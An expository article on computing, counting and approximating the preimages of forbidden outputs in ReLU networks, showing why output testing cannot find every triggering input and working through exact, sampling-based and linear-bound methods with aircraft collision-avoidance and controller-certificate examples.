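# Preimages of forbidden outputs: why testing a neural network's outputs cannot list the inputs that trigger them

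## Preimages, fibres and what a test of outputs can show

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, a set of sensor readings or a text prompt, and computes an output through a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. Training on examples sets the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, so the same input gives the same output unless the operator deliberately adds randomness.

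Engineers usually check whether a network is safe by running it on many inputs and inspecting the outputs. This is easy to do and works on any network, even one whose weights are secret. However, a network typically maps many inputs to comparatively few outputs. A bad output may come from no input, one input, or a vast number scattered across unrelated parts of the input space, and the tester finds only those that were tried.

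Dijkstra described this difficulty in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none. His remedy was to reason from the structure of the mechanism. The same remedy is available in principle for neural networks, but how much it can establish varies a great deal from one kind of network to another.

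### The terms

For example, a firm might give all employees their birthdays off but need everyone at work in the last week of December. A function maps each employee to their birthday.

The *input domain* is the set of inputs under consideration, here the staff. For a network it might be a box of sensor readings or all prompts up to a given length. The *forbidden set* is the set of outputs that must not occur, here the dates from 25 to 31 December. Its *preimage* is the set of inputs in the domain whose outputs are forbidden, here the employees born in that week. Each input in the preimage is a *triggering input*, whether or not anyone planted it. A *fibre* is the preimage of a single output, such as everybody born on 3 March. The function is *injective* if no two employees share a birthday, which is impossible in a firm of 400. It is *surjective* if every day of the year is somebody's birthday,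 so a firm of 20 is too small.

For a network f with input domain X and forbidden set Y, the preimage is f⁻¹(Y) = {x in X : f(x) is in Y}. This set is defined even though, in general, nobody can run the network backwards to recover the input. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) states that if you compute the outputs of a set of inputs and then take the preimage of those outputs, the result always contains the original inputs and usually many more. The result is guaranteed to equal the original set only if f is injective.

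The preimage depends on the input domain as well as the forbidden set. Forets and Schilling give the example of a linear step with two inputs, −0.46·x1 + 0.32·x2 + 2. The inputs that it maps to values between 2 and 3 form an infinite band across the plane, and restricting the inputs to a bounded domain leaves a finite piece of that band. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts the preimage to a box. Its running example is a small network that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "lot 1" is the region that the network labels as lot 1, which may differ from the actual lot.

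When a network controls a machine, a preimage can also identify the earlier states that lead to a later one. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) considers the preimage of an unsafe region of states under one control step, which is the set of states from which the next step lands in that region. Repeating this t times gives the starting states from which the machine is in the region after t steps.

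### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of the networks discussed below use the function ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with two of them. The inputs x1 and x2 are two sensor readings between 0 and 1, so the input domain is the unit square. Write s for their sum, x1 + x2. The output is the strength of some command:

f = ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.5)

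Commands of strength 0.4 or more are forbidden. Each ReLU is either off (zero) or on, which leaves three cases.

| Sum s | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 1.5) | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | s − 1 | 0 | s − 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | s − 1 | s − 1.5 | 2 − s |

The output stays at 0 until the sum of the readings, s, reaches 1. It then rises to 0.5 at s = 1.5 and falls back to 0 at s = 2. It equals 0.4 at s = 1.4 and again at s = 1.6, so the preimage of the forbidden set is the diagonal band 1.4 ≤ s ≤ 1.6. For any t between 1 and 2, the part of the square with s ≥ t is a right-angled triangle of area (2 − t)²/2. This area is 0.18 for t = 1.4 and 0.08 for t = 1.6, so the band has area 0.10, a tenth of the square.

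The fibres vary in shape more than one would expect from the formula. An output of 0.45 occurs at s = 1.45 and at s = 1.55, so its fibre is two parallel segments, one from (0.45, 1) to (1, 0.45) and the other from (0.55, 1) to (1, 0.55). The fibre of 0.5 is a single segment. The fibre of 0 is the triangle s ≤ 1, which is half of the square, plus the isolated corner point (1, 1). Someone who had seen the network return 0 for weak readings would have no reason to look for another 0 where both sensors are at full strength.

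The function f is not injective, because whole regions of inputs share an output. It is also not surjective onto the real numbers, because its values run only from 0 to 0.5. If the forbidden set were "0.6 or more", its preimage would be empty.

### Is it empty, how large is it, what is in it

People who ask whether a network "can be made to" produce a forbidden output may mean any of three things, and evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

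One failing test proves that a preimage is not empty. The input (0.7, 0.8) gives 0.5, so the toy network has at least one triggering input. Passing tests cannot prove that a preimage is empty unless they cover every input, so in other cases the proof requires an argument about the network itself. Forets and Schilling give an example with a small network trained to imitate the parabola x²/20. They compute the preimage of all outputs at or below zero and find that it is empty, which proves that the network never returns a negative number. The weights explain this result, because the last layer multiplies three ReLU values, none of which can be negative, by positive weights and then adds 0.33.

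The same network shows that triggering inputs may not lie where one expects them. It was trained on inputs between −20 and 20, where the parabola rises no higher than 20. Forets and Schilling asked which inputs yield outputs between 100 and 105. On the true parabola, these inputs have absolute values between 44.72 and 45.83. The network's preimage instead consists of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48, so a tester who used the formula and searched around ±45 would have missed both.

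Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measure the size of the preimage by the *violation rate*, the number of triggering inputs divided by the number of inputs in the domain. On their own toy network, also with two inputs in the unit square, they divide the square into steps of 0.01 and count 8,951 triggering inputs among 10,201, or 87.7 percent. The violation rate for the band above is 10 percent, which sampling can estimate well. Of 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the square, about 100 will trigger the forbidden output, and the observed share will usually fall between 8 and 12 percent.

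Those 100 failures are only 100 members of an infinite set. With two inputs, one could plot them and guess at a band, though its exact edges would stay uncertain, but hundreds of inputs can't be plotted this way. Even a perfectly accurate failure rate would not reveal the shape of the set, since a band, a disc and a thousand specks can each cover a tenth of a square. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore treat listing the regions as a separate problem. They observe that a verifier may return "unsafe" for two networks even if one fails only in a small patch around the counterexample and the other fails in many places.

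The three problems also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a triggering input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method stays fast on every large instance. Counting the triggering inputs is #P-complete, which is the equivalent of NP-complete for counting problems and appears to be harder. Listing them is at least as hard as counting them, because anyone with the exact list can count its entries.

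Listing the inputs that trigger forbidden outputs seems worthwhile for repairing a network. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network that marks which states of a controlled machine are safe, search for states that it wrongly marks as safe, and retrain on them. The usual search follows the network's gradients from a few starting points, and it may find nothing because it never got near the failures. They replace it with an approximate map of whole failing regions. To isolate the map's effect, they also run the same procedure with points drawn uniformly at random. For a pendulum with two state variables, the difference is modest. A verifier accepts the network after 1,563 rounds on average with the map and 1,934 with random points. For a robot arm with six state variables, the verifier accepts the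 network after 2,129 rounds with the map, but does not accept it within the limit of 5,000 with random points. The benefit depends on how well the map fits the failing set. In a cart-and-pole task, the failing set has curved edges that the method's rectangular boxes follow badly, and the certified safe region was no larger than with the usual search.

### What connects a tested input to an untested one

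Suppose a tester tries the toy network at every point of a grid with spacing 0.1, which makes 121 inputs. In the triangle s ≤ 1 there are 66 of them, and all return 0. It is tempting to conclude that the triangle is safe. For f that is true, but it does not follow from the tests. Add to f the term

10·ReLU(s − 0.5) − 20·ReLU(s − 0.55) + 10·ReLU(s − 0.6)

and call the sum g. The new term is a narrow spike, zero everywhere except between s = 0.5 and s = 0.6, where it rises to 0.5 and falls again. On the grid s is always a multiple of 0.1, so f and g agree on all 121 tests. Yet g has a second forbidden band, 0.54 ≤ s ≤ 0.56, in the middle of the supposedly safe triangle.

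This does not depend on the grid. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on n distinct points with d coordinates each. Suppose a network that reads two sensors has passed tests on 1,000 distinct inputs. For any untested input, some network with 2,004 weights reproduces all 1,000 results and gives a forbidden output at that input. The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but neither it nor the record of passed tests shows whether ordinary training would produce one.

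Drawing a conclusion about untested inputs from the tested ones requires a further assumption. Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* works this out for conventional software and argues that a set of tests should always be paired with the hypotheses that make it sufficient. One common choice is the *uniformity hypothesis*, which is that if the program passes on one member of a subdomain, it passes on all of them. On the triangle s ≤ 1, this hypothesis is true of f and false of g. A tester who assumes almost nothing must try every input, while one who assumes the program is correct needs no tests. Useful testing lies between these extremes, and weaker hypotheses require more tests.

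The assumptions used for neural networks are mainly of three kinds. The first is that the network consists of *linear pieces* with known borders. The toy network is linear where 1 ≤ s ≤ 1.5, so its outputs at three corners of that strip determine its output at every point inside. But the borders are computed from the weights, which someone who sees only outputs does not have. With the weights, one can compute the preimage exactly by working backwards through the layers, as long as there are not too many pieces.

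Another is a *bounded slope*, a limit (called a Lipschitz constant) on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The output of f never changes by more than the two readings do together. One test at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0, therefore clears every input whose readings differ from these by less than 0.4 in total. The grid can even prove that a preimage is empty. Every point of the square lies within a total distance of 0.1 of some grid point, and the largest output on the grid is 0.5, so no input gives more than 0.6. A forbidden set of "0.7 or more" therefore has no triggering inputs. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, prove a general result of this type for image classifiers. They also note that a tight value for the constant is hard to estimate, and a loose one is of little use.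 The spike in g has a slope of 10, and with that constant the same 121 tests guarantee only that the output stays below about 1.5. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of sensors. With ten sensors instead of two, a spacing of 0.1 requires about 26 billion tests.

Most everyday testing assumes a *fixed test distribution*, meaning that the inputs met in use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the inputs tested. Under this assumption, a tester who doesn't know the weights can draw conclusions about how often the network fails, but not about which inputs make it fail. The assumption can be false. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then used where it snows on nearly every trip. The same can happen with the toy network. If both readings stay below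 0.6 in every test, the output never exceeds 0.2 and the network passes however long the testing goes on. If both readings are then spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 in use, three inputs in eight trigger a forbidden command.

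## Small ReLU networks: computing and counting the triggering inputs exactly

For a small ReLU network with known weights, we can compute the triggering inputs exactly by starting from the forbidden set and working backward, one layer at a time, to the inputs.

### Undoing one layer at a time

The forbidden set must be a *polyhedron*, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities (a polytope is a bounded polyhedron). In matrix notation, the inequalities are Cy ≤ d, where y is the list of outputs and each row of C holds the coefficients of one inequality. For example, "commands of strength 0.4 or more" takes one row, and "the third output is at least as large as each of the other four" takes four.

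Each layer of a ReLU network forms weighted sums of its inputs, y = Wx + b, and then applies ReLU to every sum. Forets and Schilling undo these two steps separately. For the weighted sums they substitute. The sums satisfy Cy ≤ d exactly when C(Wx + b) ≤ d, which rearranges to

CWx ≤ d − Cb

The result is another polyhedron with the same number of inequalities. The substitution works even when W has no inverse and many inputs give the same sums. If the new inequalities contradict one another, the preimage is empty.

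ReLU requires splitting into cases because each of a layer's n neurons is either on or off, which gives 2ⁿ activation patterns. Within one pattern, ReLU leaves some coordinates unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the inequalities stay linear. Forets and Schilling take the band 0 ≤ −0.46·x1 + 0.32·x2 ≤ 1 and work out which points ReLU maps into it. Where both coordinates are positive, ReLU changes nothing, so the preimage is that part of the band. Where x1 is negative and x2 positive, ReLU sets x1 to zero. The condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.32·x2 ≤ 1, so x2 can be anything up to 3.125 and x1 can be any negative number. Where x1 is positive and x2 negative, the condition requires −0.46·x1 to be at least zero, which is impossible for positive x1. Where both are negative, ReLU maps the point to (0, 0), which lies in the band, so the whole quarter-plane belongs to the preimage.

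The single polyhedron has now become three, and the calculation traces each one back through the earlier layers separately, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages. At the inputs, it discards whatever lies outside the input domain. This leaves the complete preimage as a finite list of polytopes.

The toy network from the previous section, f = ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.5), has two neurons and so four conceivable patterns. Outputs of 0.4 or more are forbidden.

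| First neuron | Second neuron | Condition for a forbidden output | Sums s that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 ≥ 0.4 | none |
| on | off | s − 1 ≥ 0.4 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| on | on | 2 − s ≥ 0.4 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| off | on | −2·(s − 1.5) ≥ 0.4 | none |

The last pattern never occurs, because the first neuron is off only if s is at most 1 and the second is on only if s is at least 1.5. The preimage is two strips of the unit square, with areas 0.055 and 0.045, which together form the band of area 0.10.

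The same calculation finds the spike in the network g that the grid of 121 tests missed. This network has five neurons and 32 conceivable patterns, of which six occur. Between s = 0.5 and s = 0.55 the output is 10·(s − 0.5), which reaches 0.4 at s = 0.54. Between s = 0.55 and s = 0.6 it is 6 − 10·s, which drops below 0.4 after s = 0.56. The calculation therefore lists the second forbidden band, from s = 0.54 to s = 0.56, even if nobody suspected it was there.

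### Maps of aircraft advice

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard test case for these methods. The decision logic of the ACAS X family is a large table of numbers. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) explains that certified avionics hardware has too little storage for this table, so engineers have proposed using neural networks to compress it.

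*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) computes the preimage of every advisory that a small network of this kind can give. The network's inputs are the two distances that locate the other aircraft and the angle at which it approaches. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

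Matoba and Fleuret's network was much smaller than Julian and Kochenderfer's, which had five layers of 25 neurons and agreed with the table in 97 to 98 percent of cases. Matoba and Fleuret trained theirs to pick the best advisory directly, without reproducing all five scores. They also used the problem's mirror symmetry, since an aircraft on the left calls for the mirror image of the advice for one on the right. With these changes, a single layer of 24 neurons reached over 97 percent agreement. For their published map, they used 16 neurons, which reached about 96 percent, and fixed the approach angle, which left two inputs. The map shows the exact region of positions that leads to each advisory.

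The usual alternative is to divide the inputs into cells and check which advisories can occur in each. Matoba and Fleuret found that with 40 intervals per input, 5.1 percent of the cells have corners that receive different advice. With 200 intervals per input, which makes eight million cells, 1.0 percent still do. An analyst who follows an encounter over many steps has to allow for every advisory that a cell might produce, so the set of positions that seem reachable grows too large, and the excess compounds with each step. Exact regions avoid this source of error because all the inputs in a region receive the same advisory.

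A map can also show faults that can't be seen in an accuracy figure. Matoba and Fleuret point to one of Julian and Kochenderfer's networks, which matches the table closely but has islands of "strong right" inside a region of "weak right". As the danger recedes, a pilot could hear "strong right", then "weak right", then "strong right" again. Those islands were large enough to show up on a fine grid of test points, but an exact preimage would include islands of any size.

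### What the exact method requires

The calculation works only under certain assumptions about the network and the question:

- The network consists of linear pieces. Matoba and Fleuret show that this covers more than plain ReLU layers. Convolution is linear, and max pooling reduces to linear steps and ReLUs. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, only change the formula slightly. The transformers behind language models do not fit.
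- The forbidden set is a polyhedron, or a union of several. "This action has the highest score" qualifies. "This action has a probability above 30 percent" generally does not, because networks turn scores into probabilities with softmax, a function built from exponentials.
- The input domain is bounded, so that every piece has a finite size. The domain can even decide whether there are any triggering inputs. If the toy network's forbidden set were "−0.1 or less", every triggering input would have s ≥ 2.1, which is outside the unit square.
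- The network has few inputs and few neurons. The mathematics does not depend on this, but the running time does.

### From 65,536 patterns to 2³⁰⁰

Sixteen neurons allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 on/off patterns, but few of them can occur with two inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches between off and on at a straight line, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions. Adding the approach angle as a third input raises the limit to 697.

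The usual benchmark, ACAS Xu, is much larger. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Each network therefore has 300 neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns. The geometry again rules out most of them. With five inputs, the first 50 neurons create at most about 2.4 million regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible combinations of on and off. Within each region, the first layer's outputs are linear in the network's inputs, so the second layer can cut the region into at most 2.4 million smaller ones. The same limit applies at each later layer. After six layers the maximum is around 10³⁸ regions, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still far more than any computer can list. A trained network may have many fewer.

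Forets and Schilling found that most pieces were empty when they tried layers with many neurons. A backward calculation may not reveal that a piece is empty until late. When the forbidden set in the toy network is "−0.1 or less", the pattern with the first neuron off and the second on is impossible, but it passes the ReLU step because nothing connects the two neurons at that point. The contradiction appears only after substituting back to s. In a deep network, such a piece may split many times before it disappears. Forets and Schilling suggest following one piece at a time and backtracking from dead ends, which can find some of the triggering inputs without computing all of them.

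Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, solve the network's equations for the inputs. This gives a formula with free variables, and each choice of values for those variables gives one input with the desired output. But they meet the same obstacle, because a layer of M neurons requires up to 2^M separate systems of equations, and they conclude that the exact method is unusable for large networks.

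Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, ran the exact method on small networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. It returned 131 polytopes on average and took 6,352 seconds, about an hour and three quarters. They left the exact method out of their tests on larger controllers, which it could not handle.

### Why deciding and counting are hard

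Deciding whether a triggering input exists is NP-complete, and counting the triggering inputs is #P-complete, so faster computers and better ways of pruning patterns can be expected to help only so much. Katz and colleagues proved the first result in 2017 with a construction that turns a logical formula into a network. Marzari and colleagues used the same construction for counting in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*.

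Take the formula "(A or B or not C) and (not A or not B or C)", and write a, b and c for the three truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first bracket fails only when A and B are false and C is true. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. ReLU(a + b − c − 1) does the same job for the second bracket. The network

h = 2 − ReLU(c − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

therefore outputs 2 when both brackets are true and 1 when one of them fails. If outputs of 2 or more are forbidden, the triggering inputs are exactly the assignments that make the formula true, and there are six of them.

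The same recipe works for any number of brackets with three terms each, using one ReLU per bracket. A method that could quickly find a triggering input for any ReLU network, or prove that there is none, could therefore also quickly decide whether any formula of this kind can be satisfied. Nobody has a fast method for that, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

To show that counting is hard, the construction has to preserve the number of solutions. If it turned one satisfying assignment into several triggering inputs, it could still show that deciding is hard, but the counts would no longer agree. In h, satisfying assignments and triggering inputs correspond one to one, so a fast way of counting triggering inputs would also count the solutions of any such formula, which is a standard #P-complete problem. This correspondence depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1, as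 Marzari and colleagues do. If fractions were allowed, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would also give 2, although it corresponds to no assignment.

Marzari and colleagues note in their paper on enumerating safe regions that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even an approximate count of the triggering inputs that is right to within a constant factor. Such a method would have to return zero exactly when there are no triggering inputs, so it would also decide whether any exist.

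These results concern the worst case, such as a network built to encode a logic puzzle, and a network trained to steer an aircraft may be easier to analyze. Marzari and colleagues ran a modern verifier, a program that decides whether a region contains any triggering inputs, on five of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. It found a triggering input in three of them in about eight seconds each, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two had none. Their program for counting triggering inputs exactly ran for 24 hours on networks from the same benchmark without finishing. Matoba and Fleuret had conjectured that computing a preimage would be roughly as easy as a single verification, which looks too optimistic for networks of this size.

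### Counting when the inputs are continuous

The toy network has infinitely many triggering inputs, so counting them individually would be useless. One can count only the inputs on a grid, but that count depends on the grid's spacing.

| Grid spacing | Grid points | Triggering points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 18 | 14.9% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 1,071 | 10.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 100,701 | 10.05% |

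The count grows without limit, while the share approaches 10 percent, the area of the band. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the "number" of violations in a continuous domain as the portion of the domain they occupy.

A share of zero does not prove that the preimage is empty. If the toy network's only forbidden output were exactly 0.5, the triggering inputs would form a line segment, which has no area. The share also gives every part of the domain equal weight, regardless of how often the machine encounters it. Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of agents on two tasks, a grid game and robot navigation, and found that failures may lie in a few small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit. Even a few such inputs had a large effect on the system's safety.

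### Estimating the count

The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues repeatedly halves the input domain into smaller boxes. For each box, it runs the verifier twice, once to look for triggering inputs and once to look for harmless ones. If a box contains only one kind, the counter records its size and stops splitting it. The counter took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 ReLUs. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after a day. It is slow partly because boxes fit most preimages badly. The toy band consists of two polytopes, but no finite number of axis-aligned boxes fills a diagonal band exactly, so the halving continues until the boxes are as small as the grid spacing.

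CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, follows only one branch of the halving. It samples triggering inputs from the current box, cuts the box so that about half of the sample lies on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the box is small enough for an exact count. Each cut has a 1/2 chance of keeping any given triggering input, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ after s cuts gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the cuts divide the triggering inputs unevenly.

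A single estimate may still be much too high, so CountingProVe divides every estimate by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin, and keeps the lowest of t independent runs. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β, so all t runs are too high with probability at most 2^−βt. Marzari and colleagues set β = 0.02 and t = 350, which makes this probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. The result is a lower bound on the share of triggering inputs. Running the procedure on the harmless inputs and subtracting the result from 100 percent gives an upper bound.

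For one of the two-input networks, the true share was 55.22 percent, and CountingProVe returned an interval of 54.13 to 57.5 percent in 34 minutes. A ten-input network took five hours. On ACAS Xu, Marzari and colleagues examined a rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In these networks, a low score marks the preferred advice. The rule fails in 34 of the 45 networks. The intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide on average, and each took about four hours to compute.

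Plain random sampling does better than CountingProVe. For the ACAS Xu network numbered 2.1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the share of triggering inputs between 0.45 and 5.01 percent. In their later paper, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random inputs for the same network and rule in 0.6 seconds, and 0.75 percent of them were triggering inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true share lies within 0.17 percentage points of that figure with 99 percent confidence. CountingProVe also can't show that a preimage is empty. For network 3.3, where the verifier proved that there were no triggering inputs, CountingProVe returned an interval from 0 to 2.54 percent.

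### Listing boxes

Marzari and colleagues' method, ε-ProVe, locates the triggering inputs as well as counting them. It keeps the halving but replaces the verifier with sampling. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them are harmless, it lists the box as safe, and if all of them are triggering inputs, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, until the sides shrink to a chosen length ε. Boxes that are still mixed then are left off both lists.

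The guarantee is statistical. If less than 99.5 percent of a box were harmless, the probability that 3,500 random inputs from it would all be harmless would be below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Across 10,000 boxes, the chance that any such box passes the test is below 0.1 percent, which gives 99.9 percent confidence that every box on the safe list is at least 99.5 percent harmless.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share of domain listed as safe | Safe share by another method | Time |
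|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 ReLUs | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact count) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, 2 layers of 64 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampling) | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, 6 layers of 50 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampling) | 26.9 s |

These lists are quick to produce and cover nearly all of the safe inputs. For the aircraft network, they leave about 2.5 percent of the domain to search for triggering inputs, but the safe boxes may also contain some, because the guarantee allows up to 0.5 percent of each box to consist of triggering inputs. Since the boxes cover 97.47 percent of the domain, this could add up to 0.49 percent of the domain, which is most of the roughly 0.75 percent that triggering inputs occupy. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the guarantee does not rule out much when triggering inputs are this rare.

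Random sampling can miss a triggering region if the region is small enough. In the box where both readings are below 0.5, the spike in g takes up 3.6 percent of the area, so a sample of 3,500 random inputs is practically certain to hit it. If the spike's forbidden band were a hundred times thinner, a sample of that size would miss it 28 percent of the time.

A theorem also gives a lower bound on ε-ProVe's coverage, under strict conditions. If boxes with sides of at least k·ε fill the safe region exactly, and the network has d inputs, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the region. For k = 100, this is 90 percent with five inputs but only 64 percent with 22. Boxes cannot exactly fill a region with a diagonal border, such as the toy network's, so the theorem does not apply there. The theorem also requires ε^d to be greater than the permitted error, which was 0.005 in the experiments. In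 a domain with sides of length 1, the bound can then be above zero only with four inputs or fewer. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the high coverage measured on the aircraft and navigation networks.

### Shorter lists

A list of thousands of boxes is hard to read and may exhaust a computer's memory. In November 2025, Marzari and colleagues posted a method called RF-ProVe that produces far fewer boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs according to whether they give the output in question. It then builds many shallow decision trees, each of which divides the domain into boxes through a short series of yes-or-no questions about one input variable at a time. From each tree, it takes the boxes whose labeled inputs all give that output. It tests these boxes with fresh random inputs, as ε-ProVe would, and discards any box in which even one input gives a different output.

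Marzari and colleagues set the confidence at 99.9 percent and the permitted error at 0.5 percent, and aimed to cover between 75 and 90 percent of the preimage, depending on the task. The hardest task involved a flight controller that has to bring an aircraft into formation. They did not attempt image classifiers, partly because the older methods already have difficulty with this controller.

| Task | Method | Boxes or polytopes | Preimage covered | Error | Time |
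|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Climb or descend | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Climb or descend | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation flight | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation flight | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The second round of sampling keeps the error low. Without it, 3.4 percent of the listed volume in the formation task was outside the preimage, because a small box can seem to lie entirely inside the preimage when only a few of the original 20,000 inputs fall in that box.

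RF-ProVe's coverage theorem also assumes that boxes fill the preimage exactly, so in practice the coverage figures come from sampling. Covering 90 percent of the preimage is enough to understand roughly when a controller turns left, but not to block every triggering input. For that purpose, linear bounds of the kind used by PREMAP can enclose the whole set with certainty, though they also include some harmless inputs.

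### Training until the preimage is empty

An incomplete and slightly wrong list is good enough for training. For the safety certificates that Clement and colleagues described in October 2026, a state counts as a failure if the network marks it as safe and either the state already breaks a safety limit or the next step leads to a state that the network marks as unsafe. The certificate is valid only if there are no failures, so the aim is an empty preimage.

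Clement and colleagues use the RF-ProVe approach to map likely failures as a list of boxes, and they check each state drawn from a box exactly before training on it. A box that is too large therefore only wastes some samples, but a region missing from the list may leave failures uncorrected. Corsi and colleagues observed that unsafe regions move unpredictably during training, so the list goes out of date, and Clement and colleagues recompute their boxes at regular intervals.

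The proof comes from a separate verifier at the end, which covers every state in the domain and either confirms that there are no failures or returns one for further training. This is feasible because the networks are small, with two layers of 32 ReLUs (64 in one experiment) and two to six inputs. For the robot arm with six state variables, the certified region contained 70 percent of the truly safe states, compared with 49 percent when the failures came from the usual gradient search. For a model racing car with four state variables, the gradient search produced no certificate within 150 minutes, while the version with boxes produced one in 29 minutes.

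The proof applies to a ReLU network that imitates the machine's behaviour, so it holds for the machine only if the imitation is accurate. Clement and colleagues tested this in five simulated runs of the car, with obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay. The car collided in all five runs under its ordinary controller, but in none when the certificate was used to override the controller's unsafe commands.

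## PREMAP and INVPROP: enclosing the triggering inputs with linear bounds

The exact method is slow because every neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. PREMAP and INVPROP avoid much of this splitting by replacing each such neuron with two straight lines, one never below the neuron's output and one never above it. The resulting region is guaranteed either to contain the whole preimage (an over-approximation) or to lie inside it (an under-approximation).

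### Two lines in place of a bend

Suppose that, for all inputs in some region, the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always off and returns 0. If l is at least zero, it is always on and returns z. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

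The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and the user can choose its slope α. It matches the ReLU for negative z when α = 0 and for positive z when α = 1. Replacing the ReLU with these two lines is called *linear relaxation*.

To bound a whole network, the calculation works back from the output to the inputs. An upper bound on the output uses the upper line for each ReLU with a positive weight and the lower line for each ReLU with a negative weight. A lower bound uses the opposite lines. The weighted sums between the ReLUs are already linear, so the result is two linear expressions in the inputs, one never below the output and one never above it. The same calculation gives the ranges l and u, with each earlier neuron treated as the output.

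Suppose again that outputs of 0.4 or more are forbidden. The output never exceeds its upper bound, so the inputs whose upper bound is at least 0.4 include every triggering input and form an over-approximation. Any input whose lower bound is at least 0.4 must trigger a forbidden output, so these inputs form an under-approximation. If several inequalities define the forbidden set, each gets its own bound, and the approximation consists of the inputs that satisfy all the resulting conditions. Zhang and colleagues prove that both constructions are valid however loose the bounds are.

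### The toy network again

In f = ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.5), the sum s of the two readings runs from 0 to 2. The first ReLU therefore receives numbers from −1 to 1, and its upper line is s/2. The second has a negative weight, so an upper bound on f needs its lower line, α(s − 1.5). Together they give

f ≤ s/2 − 2α(s − 1.5)

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 0.4 only if s is at least 0.8. With α = 1, it reaches 0.4 only if s is at most 2.6/1.5, or about 1.73. Every triggering input meets both conditions and so lies in the band 0.8 ≤ s ≤ 1.73. This band covers about 64 percent of the square, while the preimage covers 10 percent.

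We can now split the square along the line s = 1, where the first neuron switches. Below the line both neurons are off, so the output is 0 and there are no triggering inputs. Above it the first neuron is on and returns exactly s − 1, so f ≤ s − 1 − 2α(s − 1.5). Setting α = 0 shows that triggering inputs must have s ≥ 1.4, and setting α = 1 shows that they must have s ≤ 1.6, so a single split gives the exact band.

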